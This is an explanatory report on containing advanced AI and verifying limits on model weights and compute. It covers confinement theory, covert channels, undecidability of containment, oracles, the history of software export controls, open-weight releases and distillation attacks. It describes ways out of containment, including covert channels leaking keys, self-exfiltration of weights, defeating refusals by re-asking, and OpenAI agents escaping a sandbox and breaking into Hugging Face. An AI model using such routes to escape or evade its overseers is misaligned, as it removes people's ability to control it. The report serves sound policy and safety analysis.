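# Containing advanced AI systems and verifying limits on software that can be copied

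## What containment means and what a regulator would have to check

AI containment means putting technical limits on what an AI system can reach and where copies of it can go. Developers already test new systems on isolated machines and protect the files that hold their most valuable models from theft. Some researchers want governments to go further and limit who has the hardware to build or run the most capable systems. Because some people might gain by breaking such limits, a regulator or rival country would need a way to tell whether everyone is complying.

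Containing an AI model and verifying limits on it are unusual problems because copying the model takes only a disk and a fast connection. By contrast, a state that wants another nuclear warhead needs more uranium or plutonium, which comes from plants that are hard to hide.

### Weights, training and inference

An AI model like those behind today's chatbots consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a much smaller program that does arithmetic with them. The program turns the user's text into numbers, combines these with the weights through multiplication and addition, and predicts the next token, a fragment of text. Everything the model has learned is stored in the weights. Anyone who has the weights and the program can run the model without asking the company that made it.

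Training produces a model's weights. The developer starts with random numbers, has the model predict enormous quantities of text, measures the errors, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce them, repeating these steps for weeks or months. Inference means running the finished weights to get answers. A developer can also train a finished model a little further, which is called fine-tuning. This costs far less than the original training and can change how the model behaves, including what it refuses to do.

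OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their best models, so open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, are the best guide to what a copy consists of. The model card for *Kimi K3*, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, lists 2.8 trillion parameters. At about four bits, or half a byte, each, these would take up 1.4 terabytes. Scaling factors and some parts at higher precision bring the download to 96 files totalling about 1.56 terabytes, the size that the cloud company Lambda gives. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that a successor went up in November 2026 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. K3.1 Pro is no bigger than K3. A copy that size fits on one consumer hard drive and takes about 21 minutes to send over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, which is ordinary for a data centre.

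Compute means computing power. Rules about compute count FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication. They have to distinguish total FLOP, which measures the size of a job, from FLOP per second (FLOP/s), which measures the speed of a machine. A compute threshold is an amount of either above which an activity needs a report or a licence, or has to stop. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares several draft agreements and finds outright bans on training that begin anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision typical of training. Ten thousand H100s have a theoretical speed of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, at which they would finish a job of 10²⁵ FLOP in about twelve days. Real runs take longer because the chips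 spend much of their time waiting for data.

### What containment can restrict

The most familiar restriction limits what a running system can reach. To test whether a model can break into computers, a company might have it attack a mock network inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no route to the internet. The sandbox restricts the model's access but leaves its abilities intact. Sandboxes can fail, as OpenAI found in 2026 when several of its AI agents got onto the internet.

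Where a model's weights can go is a separate matter, and Amazon has handled it in two ways. Customers can use its Nova models only through Amazon's own cloud, where they send text in and get text back but do not receive the weights. Amazon published the weights of Ergo, a model with 1.1 trillion parameters, in December 2026, according to ABC Money's *Amazon launches Ergo, a 1.1 trillion-parameter open AI model* (2026). Ergo's licence restricts resale by larger firms, but it only governs what people may lawfully do with their copies, and Amazon has no technical means of recalling them. A company that wants to keep its weights from leaving can add an egress limit, a cap on how much data may go out of the protected system in a given time. At one gigabyte a day, the exfiltration of a file the size of Kimi K3 (its unauthorised removal, by a person or by the AI itself) would take more than four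 years.

The third thing to restrict is hardware. This goes beyond containment in the narrow sense because it affects everyone who might train or run a system, not only the company that has one. The existing example is US export controls on advanced chips, which have limited sales to China since 2022, although Reuters reported in May 2026 that the United States had cleared ten Chinese firms to buy Nvidia's H200.

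These restrictions depend on one another. When the French company Mistral published the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4, it warned that the safeguards on its own servers do not automatically carry over to copies that people host themselves, according to the Russian-language article *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026). Once the weights are public, a sandbox at the developer's office confines only one copy among many. The remaining restriction is control over hardware, and its effectiveness depends on how much hardware a copy needs.

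### Why training is easier to police than use

According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running a copy takes a single cluster of only a few. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and helped to write one of the draft treaties that rest on this reasoning, so the second figure is worth checking with engineers who have no stake in the argument.

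They mostly support his claim. SGLang is an open-source program that runs models, and its *Kimi K3* instructions include a tested set-up on one server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips. They also list 16 of the older H200s or 32 H100s as alternatives, which still await final verification. Others have since got both alternatives to work. In Hugging Face's *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, a user describes a successful installation on two servers. The cloud company Hyperstack ran the model on 32 rented H100s for $64 an hour, and it was answering eleven minutes after start-up. Moonshot itself recommends 64 or more chips, according to Northflank, another cloud vendor. That probably reflects the needs of a business with many customers, but "a few" should be read as at least eight for a model of this size on current data-centre chips. One copy can also handle many requests at once. In SGLang's published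 tests, the eight-chip server accepts between 60 and 101, depending on the settings.

Training a model takes much more computation than running it. Running a model requires enough chips to hold all its weights in memory, but each token then takes comparatively little arithmetic. Training is limited by the amount of arithmetic, because the developer has to process trillions of tokens and adjust the weights along the way. The 32 H100s that can run Kimi K3 would need about ten years at full speed to complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

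To stop training, a government would have to watch a limited number of very large sites, but to stop the use of an existing model it would have to watch every cluster of a few servers. Barnett concludes that a restriction is easiest to apply before the weights exist. Deleting them afterwards would not restore the earlier position. Ordinary training spreads many copies across many chips and saves more along the way, the developer is best placed to keep one back, and nobody knows how to prove to an outsider that all of them are gone.

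Barnett's plan lets existing models keep running because it assumes that none of them is catastrophically dangerous, which for him includes any system that someone could modify into a dangerous one or that could substantially help to build one. If that assumption is wrong, the easier option is already gone. The gap between training and inference may also narrow. Some models give better answers when they run for longer, so inference can supply some of the ability that used to come from training, though heavy use of this kind might also need a large cluster. Better methods also keep reducing the compute that a given level of ability requires, by a factor of 3 to 60 a year on the estimates Barnett collects. A level of ability that requires 10,000 chips today would require 32 in a little over five years at the low rate, or in about seventeen months at the high one. Neither rate has to continue,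 but the range is so wide that nobody can say how long a training threshold would stay useful unless regulators repeatedly lowered it or limited the research itself.

### Checking, enforcing, and who does the checking

Verification gives one party justified confidence that another is keeping a rule, for example through an inspector's sealed camera in a data centre. Enforcement is action to prevent, stop or punish a breach, such as using a switch to cut the power. Either can fail without the other. Inspectors may find a breach that no government is willing to punish, and a heavy penalty does little to deter someone who expects to stay hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, stop at detection and leave the response open. Barnett thinks that deterrence between states might in extreme cases need military force against a violator's AI development, but concedes that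 leaders might be unwilling to commit to it.

The available checks also depend heavily on who is checking whom. The literature calls the party that claims to comply the prover and the party that checks the claim the verifier. A regulator checking a company in its own country can, where the law allows, demand records, protect whistleblowers, obtain electricity data from utilities and keep inspectors permanently on site. Barnett takes the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a model for such permanent inspection. A state checking a rival can do none of this unless the rival agrees. It can use satellites without permission, but Koopmanschap and Barten note that aircraft need access to airspace and power monitoring needs the utilities' help.

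In the international case, the party that has to prove compliance is a state rather than a company. A state that cheats doesn't have to hide from its own government, as a company would, and can put the chips on a military base. Even an honest state that has tracked every chip in the country may be unable to show a rival that its closed military sites hold none. Barnett points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep distrust, as a sign that states will sometimes open such places, but he doubts that today's leaders would do so for AI. He also argues that domestic verification tends to become international, because a country that restrains only its own companies risks falling behind and will not keep that up for long without some assurance about its competitors.

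### The three questions a verifier must answer

Any verifier's work consists of answering three questions about hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten divided the work this way, building on an earlier draft treaty.

The verifier has to check that declared hardware, meaning the chips it has been told about, does only what is permitted. Knowing a chip's location is not enough, because the same chip can train a forbidden model in the morning and answer customers' questions in the afternoon. Proposals include inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and repeating part of the declared work to see whether the results match. If none of these convinces the verifier, the prover can switch the chips off and let the verifier confirm that they stay off, but this also ends all their lawful use.

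A verifier would have to check whether new chips reach declared sites. This is easier because only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. A verifier could follow each chip from the factory to its data centre. But smugglers divert some chips along the way, and the check would not cover chips sold before tracking began.

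To check for undeclared hardware, the verifier has to establish a negative, with no chip to start from. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to be the first of the three checks to break down as thresholds fall. They estimate that the smallest facility satellites can reliably find has about 10,000 H100-equivalents and draws some 10 megawatts, though they note that this number rests on a single open analysis and assumes nobody is trying to hide the building. An installation of 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre container. Outsiders can hope to see a site at the lower end of what frontier training takes, but a cluster for running one copy of Kimi K3 is some three hundred times smaller.

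### What kinds of evidence there are

The evidence on whether limits like these would hold, and whether anyone would notice a breach, is very uneven. Mathematical results about confining a program cover every case that meets their assumptions, but real computers often do not meet them. Earlier attempts to restrict software show what people do once copies circulate, although most of that software ran on any computer, unlike frontier models. Security designs, which engineers grade by the strength of the attacker they should stop, set out what protection would require, but unbuilt designs have not been tested against attackers. Laboratory experiments can measure a single step, such as whether a model can copy itself to another machine, under conditions that the experimenter chose.

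The containment failures of 2026 are the most direct evidence about real systems, but they include only the breaches that somebody noticed. Protocols for monitoring declared chips are largely proposals and prototypes, so they can show that a check is possible in principle but seldom that it would work against a determined state. Searches for hidden data centres that rely on public information give a lower bound on what can be detected, since intelligence agencies do not publish what they can see. Current statutes determine what an inspector may demand. Draft treaties show what their drafters think a workable agreement would contain, and the arms-control agreements they draw on show how much intrusion rival states have accepted in exchange for limits on missiles and warheads that inspectors could count.

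## What theory says about confining a program

Computer scientists were already working on confining programs in the early 1970s, when many customers shared one large computer and sometimes had to give confidential data to a program that somebody else owned. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could use such a program without its owner getting the data. He defined confinement as constraining a program while it runs so that it cannot transmit information to any program except its caller. The constraint has to work on any program, including one written to leak data, but it doesn't have to let every program finish its job. A program that tries to leak may get stuck.

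Lampson also pointed out that leaks are harder to notice than other failures. A wrong calculation gives the customer a wrong answer as evidence, but there is generally no sign when the customer's data is passed to the program's owner.

### Channels that nobody designed

Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three groups. Storage channels are places, such as files, where the confined program can write and another program can read, immediately or later. Legitimate channels are outputs the program is supposed to produce, such as the bill for a service, which the service's owner has to see. Using a fixed format for bills limits the information they can leak to a few bits or tens of bits. Covert channels are effects that nobody intended for communication, such as the load a program puts on the machine.

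Covert channels exist because programs share resources. Two programs on one computer use the same processor, memory and disks, so the work of one affects how fast the other runs. Anything that one program can vary and another can observe can carry information, even if it wasn't designed to. Making the effect smaller slows the leak but doesn't close the channel, because a suitable code can get a message reliably through any noise that doesn't block the signal completely.

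The rate of a covert channel still matters a great deal. At one bit per second, leaking a file the size of Kimi K3's weights would take almost 400,000 years, but leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take about four minutes. A channel too slow to leak the weights in any practical time could therefore still leak the key that protects them.

Forbidding a program to call any other program is enough to guarantee confinement. Lampson called this total isolation and thought it "quite impractical", since even ordinary input and output involve the supervisor, the core of the operating system. His alternative is to trust the supervisor and confine every untrusted program that the confined one calls. The supervisor must then block each channel through which information could leak, and he doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to list all the channels in a system of even moderate complexity.

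For legitimate and covert channels he proposed masking, in which the caller determines what goes into the channel. For example, a company can fix a bill in advance by issuing a purchase order. Masking a covert channel may require the supervisor to slow the program down, and the overhead can be high. Course slides from Portland State University (2007) quote a 1975 paper by Steven Lipner, who found that storage and legitimate channels could be closed with little overhead but that closing the covert channel seemed to impose "a direct and unreasonable performance penalty". A customer who can tolerate some leakage can instead cap the channel's capacity, which has less overhead. An egress limit on model weights applies the same idea to a network connection.

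### From the halting problem to containment

Confinement in this sense is about what gets out of the box. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) assume for the sake of argument that a perfect box already holds a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than the most gifted people. They ask instead whether experts testing it could guarantee a correct verdict that it is harmless, and so know that the box is safe to open. The title is misleading, because the paper proves nothing about whether the box leaks.

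The argument uses a program R and its input D, which may be as complex as the state of the world. R(D) is what happens when R runs on D. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting on the world when there is reason to predict that R(D) will harm people, and lets it act otherwise. This takes two functions. Harm(R, D) returns "true" if R(D) would harm people and "false" if not. Control(R, D) uses the result of Harm to block or allow the run.

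To show that Harm cannot exist, they relate it to the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure answers this correctly for every program and every input. If such a procedure existed, someone could write a program that ran the procedure on the program's own code and then did the opposite of what it predicted. The program would stop if the prediction was "runs forever" and loop if the prediction was "stops", so the prediction would be wrong either way.

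The reduction then goes as follows:

1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm(T, I), which first runs T on I and then runs HarmHumans(), a routine that harms people and takes a finite time.
3. T runs cut off from the outside world and cannot hurt anyone by itself. HaltHarm therefore does harm if T halts, and does none if T runs forever, because it never reaches the second instruction.
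4. Suppose that Harm gave the right answer for every program. Applied to HaltHarm(T, I), it would return "true" exactly when T halts.
5. Anyone with Harm could then solve the halting problem for every T and I. Turing proved this impossible, so Harm does not exist.

This argument covers programs in general. To extend it to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that such a machine must be able to simulate any program on any input, and that its language includes at least one operation that harms people. A procedure that could decide, for any input, whether this machine would harm people would have to decide the same for every program, so they conclude that the containment problem is incomputable.

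Henry Gordon Rice's 1953 theorem extends the result to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Alfonseca and colleagues treat superintelligence as such a property, which would mean that no regulator could have a test for it that works on every program. A compute threshold avoids this difficulty because it can be checked by counting operations as the chips perform them, without predicting what the program will do.

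### What the proof leaves open

Publicity for the paper claimed more than the proof supports. IMDEA Networks, a co-author's institute, announced in *The challenge of controlling a Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* that the team had shown that controlling a superintelligent AI would not be possible. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge answered such readings in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), arguing that engineers only need to understand the particular program in front of them, even though no procedure can predict every program. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no method can prove or disprove every mathematical statement.

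Busy beavers, an example that Alfonseca and colleagues use, illustrate the difference. A busy beaver is the machine that writes the most symbols before it stops, among all simple machines with the same number of internal states. No algorithm can identify busy beavers in general, and in 2021 about 40 machines with five states were still unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration settled all of them and proved that the leading candidate, a machine found in 1989 that stops after 47,176,870 steps, holds the record. As the paper explains, "incomputable" here means that the method has to grow more complex without limit as the machines get bigger. It does not mean that the problem is unsolvable for any given size.

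The weakest step is the added assumption. A machine that can run any program need not do so, and CSER argues that engineers could build an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines, even one that surpasses people at every task they routinely face. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, yet nobody concludes from this that human behaviour is unpredictable in principle. I think this reply is logically sound, but it is less reassuring in practice because companies now sell AI agents that write and run programs, which is close to what the assumption describes. CSER also warns that a program whose behaviour is predictable in principle may still be too complex for anyone to predict.

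*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), the first circulated version of the argument, called "such containment" impossible. The journal version, which appeared before the reply, narrowed the claim to "total containment" and added that approximate methods might judge harmfulness with an error rate that is arbitrarily small but never zero. That helps developers less than it seems to, because an error rate is an average over many programs, and they need to know about one program, which their own training may have shaped to pass the check.

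Several safeguards remain available after the proof:

- **Building a restricted system.** Formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that a program meets a specification, works on limited classes of programs, and engineers have applied it to train scheduling. Alfonseca and colleagues think it useless for a superintelligence, which would need rich sensors and a general programming language to work on problems like epidemics. That is an argument about what people would want from the machine, and someone willing to settle for less can escape it.
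- **Cutting the outputs.** A rule that blocks every run needs no prediction at all. It fails the paper's definition of containment only because it also blocks the harmless runs.
- **Switching the system off.** An operator can stop any program after an hour without knowing whether it would have halted. The reviewer Brian Clegg, whom the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 13* quotes, thought that people could always pull the plug, if necessary by shutting down the power station. This works if the operator acts in time and knows where every copy is.

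### Usefulness against isolation

A sealed computer whose output nobody reads is safe but useless, so most proposals allow some output and try to keep it narrow. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined the oracle, an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. It concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

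In the 1973 terminology, an oracle's answer is a legitimate channel, and masking cannot close it. Masking works for a bill because the customer can work out the amount beforehand, but people need an oracle for answers they can't work out themselves. If an engineer changes a design because of an answer, the oracle has affected the world through the engineer. Nick Bostrom made the point more generally in *Superintelligence* (2014). According to the philosopher John Danaher's summary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Bostrom thought perfect isolation virtually impossible because any interaction with a person would compromise it.

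Isolation also takes money and time, which gives developers a reason to weaken it. Bostrom expected some sponsors not to accept the loss of function. Tripwires are tests that shut a system down when it crosses some boundary, and he worried that developers whose project kept stopping might grow impatient and undermine them.

In *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy graded containment measures by how much they burden developers and the system. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means an AI with roughly human abilities across many fields. A measure is "light" if it takes a developer no more effort than adopting a software library, "medium" if it noticeably slows the system or the work on it, and "heavy" if it severely reduces performance or usefulness. An accessible off-button adds almost no burden. Restricting an AI to a small number of multiple-choice answers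 is effective but heavy. They thought that ordinary research at the time did not need, and would not adopt, anything beyond light measures, but that light measures would probably not be enough for systems that had shown they could improve themselves.

They wanted containers mainly for testing, so besides keeping the system in, a container has to protect the logs from tampering, make runs repeatable, restore the hardware to a clean state and prevent simultaneous tests from communicating. Disconnecting the machine from every network does little to meet these other requirements. Testing is also circular, because a test to show whether an AI is safe to test may itself be unsafe.

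The best reply to the oracle's critics is that a narrow output strictly limits how much information can get out. An answer chosen from k permitted options carries at most log₂ k bits, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit and a choice among four at most two. A thousand yes-or-no answers carry at most 125 bytes, roughly the length of a short sentence. The limit holds however intelligent the system is. But it doesn't limit the harm an answer can cause, and one wrong "yes" about a drug's safety could kill people who act on it. Narrow outputs are most useful where someone can check the answer without trusting its source, for instance by running a mathematical proof through a separate program and releasing only the verdict. Much of what people want from AI, such as advice or long programs, is neither narrow nor easy to check.

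Bostrom and others therefore treat containment as a supplement to alignment, the work of giving an AI goals that agree with human interests. *Superintelligence 13* compares boxing to slowing down research, in that it gives people more time but the contained AI may be overtaken as soon as someone less careful builds an unconstrained one. The guide adds that this view may be too pessimistic, since a contained system could do useful work or help bring about a more stable situation.

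### Applying the arguments to real models

A present-day language model halts because the program that runs it does a bounded amount of arithmetic for each token and stops at a length limit. If the model can write and run other programs, the operator can put a time limit on those as well. It is harder to prove that a model will do no harm, because nobody has a formal definition of harm that a proof could use, and harm depends on how people and other machines react to the output. Engineers also have no general method for working out from the weights what a model will do with every possible prompt. The halting problem does not show that these gaps in knowledge are permanent.

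It may be easier to prove things about the container than about the model. A sandbox is an ordinary program that its designers can keep small, and CSER notes that researchers have already proved that an operating system was implemented correctly. Such a proof for a sandbox could cover any program inside it, including one that nobody understands. It would still assume that the hardware works as specified and that the specification includes every channel that matters. Babcock and colleagues list hardware faults that corrupt memory even when programs are written in safe languages, and Lampson's doubt that a list of channels can ever be completed applies to specifications too.

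Finding the probability that a particular model will escape a particular sandbox takes tests on the actual system, because neither the channel analysis nor the undecidability proof gives that probability. Babcock and colleagues suggested putting a security researcher in the AI's position to see what the researcher could do. They expected some components to fail, so they proposed several layers of protection with intrusion detectors. Ideally the detectors would be in the outer layers, where a program that had broken through an inner layer would find them harder to spot and avoid. If a detector caught the program, the developers could shut it down before it got further.

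## The record of attempts to restrict software that can be copied

Governments and companies have often tried to restrict software that they couldn't lock away because it had to be sold or used. They relied on export licences, copy protection and lawsuits. The best-known cases are encryption, DVDs and the spyware that police forces buy. In all three, determined people could get copies, but the restrictions still affected what large companies sold.

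### Encryption

For decades, US law treated strong encryption as a munition, and exporters needed a licence from the State Department. In the early 1990s the department readily approved mass-market software only if its encryption was weak, typically with 40-bit keys. The government restricted exports because it wanted to keep reading foreign communications. The Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) quotes an official who feared that the spread of encryption would help foreign intelligence targets, terrorists and drug smugglers hide their messages.

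In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann wrote PGP, a program that gave ordinary computer users encryption meant to withstand governments, and let people copy it for free. Users posted it online, and it soon reached other countries. Federal investigators investigated Zimmermann for about three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. US export rules exempted printed code but required a licence for the same code on a floppy disk. MIT Press published PGP's code as a book in 1995, and two years later volunteers in Europe scanned the printed pages of a newer version to make a copy that nobody had exported electronically.

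Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, challenged the rules in court. The State Department had told him that he needed a licence to publish an encryption method as a paper, a program or instructions in English, though it later dropped its claim about the paper. By the time his case reached the Ninth Circuit, the Commerce Department ran the licensing. Its rules treated posting encryption software on the internet as export unless the publisher took adequate precautions against transfers abroad. Officials had 90 days to decide an application or pass it to the President, who had no deadline, and no court could review the final decision. In May 1999 a divided panel held that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a rule that makes people get permission before they speak.

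The *Bernstein* ruling does not prove that the US government cannot restrict code, though people often cite it as proof. The court withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, and the government loosened its rules before the rehearing. The judges then sent the case back to the lower court, where it continued into 2003. The original panel had also relied on the fact that programmers write source code for people to read, which is hardly true of model weights.

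The new rules of January 2000 let companies export mass-market encryption with keys of any length after a technical review. Anyone could post source code online after notifying the government, though embargoes and some controls on sales to foreign governments remained. By then the old policy could do little to keep encryption from foreign buyers, since researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries in 1999.

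Export controls delayed the everyday use of strong encryption abroad. Most people used the encryption built into their browser, and Netscape's international version had 40-bit keys. In 1995 a French researcher broke one of these keys in eight days, using idle time on about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. Much software still supported weak keys long after the policy ended. In 2015 security researchers found that attackers could force many websites and browsers, including American ones, to fall back on export-grade keys.

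### DVD copy protection

The film industry encrypted its films with a scheme called CSS, which was backed by law. An industry body licensed the keys to companies that agreed to build players without a copying function. In October 1999 Jon Lech Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and two people he knew online released DeCSS, a small program that removed the encryption. One licensee had poorly protected the key in its software player, which helped them. The studios could not replace CSS without making millions of existing players useless.

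The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 made it illegal in the United States to distribute tools for breaking such locks. Under this law, a federal court barred the hacker magazine *2600* from posting DeCSS or linking to it. An appeals court upheld the order in 2001. It accepted that code is speech but held that Congress could regulate what the code does. But Norwegian courts acquitted Johansen twice, and in 2004 a California court lifted an order against another publisher of the program because CSS was by then so widely known that it was probably no longer a trade secret.

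Anyone could find DeCSS with a search engine, and protesters printed it on T-shirts. The law worked much better against businesses. The company 321 Studios closed in 2004 after courts stopped it from selling a DVD-copying program, and RealNetworks lost a similar case in 2009. The film industry also learned to plan for leaks. The system that protects Blu-ray discs lets its operators revoke a compromised player's keys, so the player cannot open later discs. A developer that has published a model's weights has no comparable way to disable the copies.

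### Intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states that coordinate export controls on arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses. Each member enforces the shared control list through its own law. In December 2013, after reports that European companies had sold spyware to governments that used it against dissidents, the members added systems for creating, delivering or controlling "intrusion software". They left the intrusion software itself off the list, so a person who crossed a border with an infected phone would not be treated as exporting a controlled item.

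This wording still covered much of what security researchers do, because a tool for testing a network may look the same as a tool for attacking it. When the US Commerce Department proposed its version in 2015, it received more than 260 comments, most of them critical, and withdrew the proposal. Hewlett-Packard pulled out of a hacking contest in Tokyo that year because of the legal complications. In 2017 the members exempted reporting software flaws and responding to attacks. The American rule took effect only in 2022, more than eight years after the original decision.

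The controls could do little about theft. In July 2015 an intruder published about 400 gigabytes of data from Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company, including its source code, and within days criminals were using the flaws it revealed. Governments had more power over the companies. Italy revoked Hacking Team's general export licence in 2016, so the firm needed separate permission for sales outside the European Union. In 2023 German prosecutors charged four former managers of the spyware maker FinFisher with selling to Turkey without a licence.

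### The LLaMA leak and open release

Meta made a similar attempt in February 2023 with its AI model LLaMA, offering the weights to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. The model came in four sizes of up to 65 billion parameters. About a week later, somebody posted a file-sharing link to the weights on the message board 4chan. At two bytes per parameter, the largest version took up about 130 gigabytes, one-twelfth the size of Kimi K3. Meta sent copyright notices to websites that hosted copies, but users of a file-sharing network download from one another without a central site. Within another week or so, a programmer had the smallest version running on a laptop.

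The licence still gave companies a reason not to build products on the leaked files. But in July 2023 Meta released the successor, Llama 2, under terms that allowed most commercial uses. The restriction had controlled access to the weights for about a week and limited what businesses could lawfully do with them for about five months.

A deliberate release is as hard to reverse as a leak. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that a company that keeps its weights can watch for misuse, ban users, improve its safeguards and withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it can do none of this to the copies, and their owners can often train away the model's refusals. AISI's testers did not need to retrain DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, to get past its refusals. When it occasionally refused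 a hacking task, they asked again a few times and it complied. If a developer has shared weights with only a small group, Barnett thinks that authorities might still stop the weights from spreading further, though they could hardly be sure they had succeeded.

### Why developers publish weights anyway

AISI lists several advantages of open weights for their users. A hospital or a bank can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending data to the developer, adapt it to a particular task, and rely on it not to change or disappear. Outside researchers can examine the weights directly, which some safety research requires, including some of AISI's own. With a closed model, they have only the access the company allows.

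Open release also lets people build things that no large company would sell them. *The State of Open Source AI* (Mozilla, 2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that makes speech models for the Māori language, and farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava disease on a phone without a signal. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but its price comparison is easy to check. In September 2026 the best open model scored three points below the best closed model on a common index and cost 60 per cent as much. Mozilla also says that policymakers in Washington debated a ban on open weights that summer and decided against it.

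The argument that open-weight models help defenders is more disputed. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese firm Z.ai, to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic in the same article finds this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

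Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an experiment that supports the critic on this point. Firefox's developers publish the code that fixes a security flaw before most users receive the update. Epoch's researchers gave such fixes to GLM-5.3, a later model from Z.ai, and it turned them into working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. Defenders could use the same model to find flaws earlier, but they would also have to get the repairs to users faster. The case for openness was easier to make for encryption, because encryption mostly protects the person who uses it.

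### How far open models trail closed ones

If open models soon match closed ones, protecting the closed weights only delays the spread of the same abilities. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated this delay for the first five months of 2026. For each day, it took the best open model available and found the latest date when the leading model was not significantly better on an index that combines many tests. The average lag was four months. It rises to six months if the open model has to score higher than the leading model it is catching up with. Epoch's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

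A newer comparison, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka (2026), measures an open model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached its score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December, no better open model had replaced it, and the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 175 days behind at its release. The lags of earlier flagships show no steady trend: 71 days for Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025 and 95 for Kimi K3 in 2026.

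These estimates probably understate the lag. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. It also notes that closed laboratories do not always release their best systems. The essay *How far behind are open models* found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also mentions that testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which may degrade the models and make the gap look larger than it is.

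The lag in hacking ability matters most for the argument about misuse. AISI compared GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, with older closed models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models four months older. On a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months through most of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on its index of cyber ability.

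Open models that lag by a few months can still be much less capable. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. AISI warns that its figures do not show whether open models will repeat the unusually large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. It treats the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed systems to fix the flaws they find. Defenders have had roughly four to seven months, according to the cyber estimates, and would have less if somebody stole the closed models' weights.

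### Copying abilities without copying the weights

Open models may keep up partly through distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many prompts, collects the answers, and trains a weaker model to give similar ones. Shortly after the LLaMA leak, a team at Stanford used 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model to turn the smallest LLaMA into a passable chatbot for less than $600. The stronger model can also grade the weaker one's work during training. The weaker model acquires some of the skills that the prompts called for, without anyone copying the stronger model's weights.

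Companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but they object when rivals distil them through false accounts. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 13 million exchanges with its model Claude to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. According to Anthropic, the three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts altogether. Much of the traffic came through resellers that spread it over many accounts and replaced any that Anthropic banned. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

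An egress limit designed to stop the theft of weights would not stop someone from copying a model through its answers. If the answers averaged 1,000 tokens of about four bytes each, 16 million answers would total 64 gigabytes, about 4 per cent of the size of Kimi K3's weights. The answers also leave through the channel that paying customers use, which Lampson called a legitimate channel. Anthropic has to look for patterns instead, such as tens of thousands of similar prompts from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

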